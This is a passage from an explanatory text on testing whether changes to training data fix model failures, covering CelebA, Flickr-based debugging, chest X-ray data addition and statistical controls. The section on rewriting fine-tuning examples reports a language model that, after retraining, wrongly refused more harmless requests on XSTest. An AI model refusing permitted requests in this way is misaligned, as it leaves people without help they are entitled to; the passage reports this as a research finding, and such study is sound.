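D3M matches or nearly matches methods that use many more group labels. Last-layer retraining beats it on Waterbirds, but last-layer retraining fits its new layer to the validation set, which has 133 examples of the smallest group, while the training set has only 56. It therefore also gets more data about the failing group. The table has no error bars, and differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 56.7% to 75.6% on the age task is much too large to be explained that way.

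### Scarce examples or misleading ones

On the age task, D3M gained 19 points without adding any images of old women or young men, the two smaller groups. Scarcity was a natural diagnosis, because the training set had about 10,000 images of these groups and about 40,000 of old men and young women. But the existing images of the smaller groups were enough for much better accuracy, and other training images had been lowering it.

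Imbalance alone doesn't explain the result either, because D3M beat subsampling's 68.5% while removing far fewer images. Some images in the larger groups must have done more harm than others.

To find out which, the researchers used the other annotations in CelebA, such as hair colour. The most harmful images included those labelled both "young" and "gray hair", and those labelled both "old" and "bushy eyebrows". Many had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey. Removing every image with one of the five most harmful label combinations, without using the scores of individual images, raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%.

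D3M's success is therefore better evidence of misleading examples than of scarcity, but it doesn't show whether those examples were mislabelled or were correctly labelled images that strengthened the link between age and gender. Correcting the labels of the flagged images and retraining would help to distinguish the two. Scarcity could still be part of the cause, because an experiment that only removes images can't show whether adding images of old women would help.

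### Collecting data near the failures

A repair that adds data is a more direct test of scarcity. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) chose 160 ImageNet classes that were difficult for 20 accurate networks. They took 1,031 photos from these classes that a standard network had misclassified and searched a large pool of Flickr images for similar ones. For each misclassified photo, they added up to 46 training images, which they chose by comparing embeddings from DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. They searched only among the results for the photo's correct class name to avoid adding images of the wrong object.

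Singla and colleagues kept 719 other misclassified photos for testing and never used them to choose data. For comparison, they also trained one network on the same number of new images, 47,426, picked at random from the same classes, and another on the whole pool of 952,022 images.

The original network gets all 719 test errors wrong by definition, so any other network is likely to do better on them. A network retrained with similar images got 29.6% of them right, and one retrained with random images got 20.2%. About two thirds of the apparent gain therefore didn't depend on choosing similar images. Some of it may not have depended on new data either, because a network retrained on the old data would probably make slightly different errors.

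The original network made the 719 errors on a set of 1,668 test photos and got the other 949 right. The percentages that Singla and colleagues report are enough to calculate how many of those errors each network corrected and how many new ones it made.

| Images added | Old errors corrected | New errors made | Accuracy on all 1,668 photos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.9 |
| Whole pool | 166 | 217 | 53.8 |
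| Random images | 145 | 113 | 58.8 |
| Similar images | 213 | 97 | 63.9 |

Adding the similar images improved the network by seven points. Adding the random images corrected 145 errors but caused 113 new ones, which cancelled most of the benefit, and adding the whole pool made the network worse. All three changes would have appeared to work in a test of only the old errors.

Testing on new photos also mattered. Similar images beat random ones by 19.5 points on the misclassified photos that had guided the search, but by only 9.5 points on the 719 photos not used in it.

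This is fairly good evidence that the training data lacked images like the failures. However, search results are noisy, and a Flickr image that closely resembles a correctly labelled photo of a king snake is more likely to show a king snake than a random search result is. The similar images may have helped partly because their labels were more accurate. A better control would have used images similar to photos of the same class that the network already got right, since those would probably have had equally good labels.

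### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Different changes to the same training examples can also give conflicting answers. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behaviour, then selected the top 2.5%, which should encourage it, and the bottom 2.5%, which should discourage it.

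The researchers deleted each set, doubled its weight, or rewrote its answers to say that the question can't be answered. They made the same changes to random sets of equal size and kept the order of the training data fixed. If the influence scores were right, deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should have made the models decline more often. Those two changes had small, inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

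| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting an example removes the old answer and adds a new one, so a successful rewrite can't show that the old answer caused the failure. It does show that the example was a good place to teach the behaviour. Deleting the harmful examples did not reliably help, and rewriting the supposedly helpful ones also worked. Without those two results, a developer might conclude that the harmful examples had caused the failure.

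Rewriting the random sets added just as many examples of declining to answer as rewriting the influential sets, but raised the rate by at most 5.5 points, compared with 7 to 21 points. The models may have lacked examples of declining particular kinds of question, a gap that counting all examples of declining would not reveal.

Some results also got worse. The 7-billion-parameter model was right to decline 77% of the time before the harmful examples were rewritten and 68% of the time afterwards. In a second experiment, rewriting the helpful examples made the model refuse dangerous requests more often, but its score on XSTest, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, fell from 52% to 25%.

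### When more data does harm

A repair can succeed despite a wrong diagnosis, and it can also fail despite a correct one if the new data brings a new problem. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases on chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. They tested on both hospitals and, at each, measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease. Accuracy for the worst-performing group fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the added data came from one of the hospitals in the test. When they kept the size of the training set fixed, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

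Compton and colleagues attribute this to a new spurious correlation. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another, so when the two are combined, the hospital becomes a clue to the disease. Networks can easily pick up this clue, since a network trained to identify hospitals could tell one pair of collections from the other almost perfectly from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on the patients for whom the clue gives the right answer and fell on the others.

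The clue may not explain the whole drop. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare also makes a network less likely to report that disease anywhere, and the study measured accuracy without adjusting the threshold. Worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only about 16% in the typical case, so the threshold was probably poor to begin with.

Adding a second hospital's X-rays had made the network worse in 47 cases. Discarding X-rays of patients without the disease until the disease was equally common at both hospitals improved 45 of these cases, but only 33 of them then did better than a network trained on one hospital. Where the second hospital's X-rays had helped, the same balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it threw away useful data.

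In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found a similar mix of benefit and harm when predicting which patients would die, using intensive-care records from 12 hospitals. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. They measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The classifier's scores correlated at −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race didn't significantly predict that performance.

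Adding data from the three most similar hospitals had an erratic effect on worst-group accuracy, raising it from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowering it from 75% to 50% at another. Shen and colleagues suggest that the fall was due to small samples. If so, small samples may also explain the equally large rise.

### Controls for a proposed repair

A developer who thinks the pet classifier needs more cats in snow could extend the earlier comparison between snow photos and ordinary ones to four versions of the data, and train on each version with several random seeds.

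| Change to the training data | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No change | How much accuracy varies by chance |
| Add 2,000 photos of cats in snow | The effect of the proposed repair |
| Add 2,000 random photos from the same source | Whether any new data would help as much |
| Add 2,000 photos of cats at night | Whether a wrong diagnosis would work equally well |

The last version works like a placebo in a drug trial. The developer picks a plausible group that the errors don't point to, such as cats at night, then collects and labels its photos with the same care. This is a stricter control than random photos because it also matches the targeted collection's higher quality and larger share of cats. If the night photos improve accuracy on cats in snow as much as snow photos do, the classifier may have just needed more good photos of cats.

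Even if adding snow photos helps more than the control does, the developer has to rule out the link between snow and dogs as the cause of the failure, for example by removing photos of dogs in snow. If the developer used influence scores to diagnose the failure and removed data to fix it, the matching control is to remove the same number of examples at random from the same groups.

Checks on other groups can reveal a false success. A classifier that labels more animals as cats will get more cats in snow right, but it will also mislabel more dogs in snow. Rosser and Lee found a similar problem when they filtered fine-tuning data to make a language model refer to ethical theories less often. One method seemed to succeed, but the retrained model also scored like the model before fine-tuning on all the other behaviours, because it had learned less from fine-tuning.

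Reversing a repair provides further evidence. Rosser and Lee did this for refusal, the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. A model trained only on coding problems had not learned to refuse more often, but refusals increased when they added the quarter of the full dataset that their methods had ranked highest for refusal. When removing examples reduces a behaviour and adding them increases it, the effect is much harder to attribute to chance or to a general loss of ability.

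### What fifty test photos can show

The rise from 60% to 70% on 50 photos means 35 correct answers instead of 30. If the developer tested the old and new classifiers on separate random samples of 50, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +29 points, so the result is compatible with a harmful change and with a very good one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size, the developer would need about 350 photos in each sample.

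Testing both classifiers on the same photos is usually more precise, because a photo that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other. Only the photos on which the classifiers disagree then matter. If the new classifier corrects b errors and makes c new ones on n photos, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table shows three ways to gain five correct answers. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as this one if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either classifier.

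| Errors corrected | New errors | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.6 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.40 |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, so pairing gives no advantage there. Even in the first row, the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the experiment with Flickr images, adding similar images corrected 213 errors and caused 97 on 1,668 photos. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.7 for separate samples, so the seven-point gain is far too large to be explained by which photos happened to be in the test.

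A paired test compares two particular classifiers, but the diagnosis concerns the average effect of changing the data. Measuring that effect requires several training runs on each version of the data. In the CelebA results from Idrissi and colleagues, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across five runs of standard training and 2.3 points across five runs with subsampling. The average was 5.9 points higher with subsampling, with a standard error of √(3.7²/5 + 2.3²/5) ≈ 1.9, so subsampling very probably helped. With one run of each, the standard error would have been 4.4 points. More runs don't make up for too few test photos, because if ten classifiers are tested on the same 50 photos, anything unusual about those photos affects all ten results.

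The way the developer found the failing group can also create a false improvement. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 70% on each of 20 groups, and the developer tests it on 50 photos from each. By chance, the lowest-scoring group will average about 58%. A developer who picks that group, retrains and tests on fresh photos can expect a score of about 70% even if the new data did nothing. The developer can avoid this mistake by also testing the old classifier on the fresh photos.
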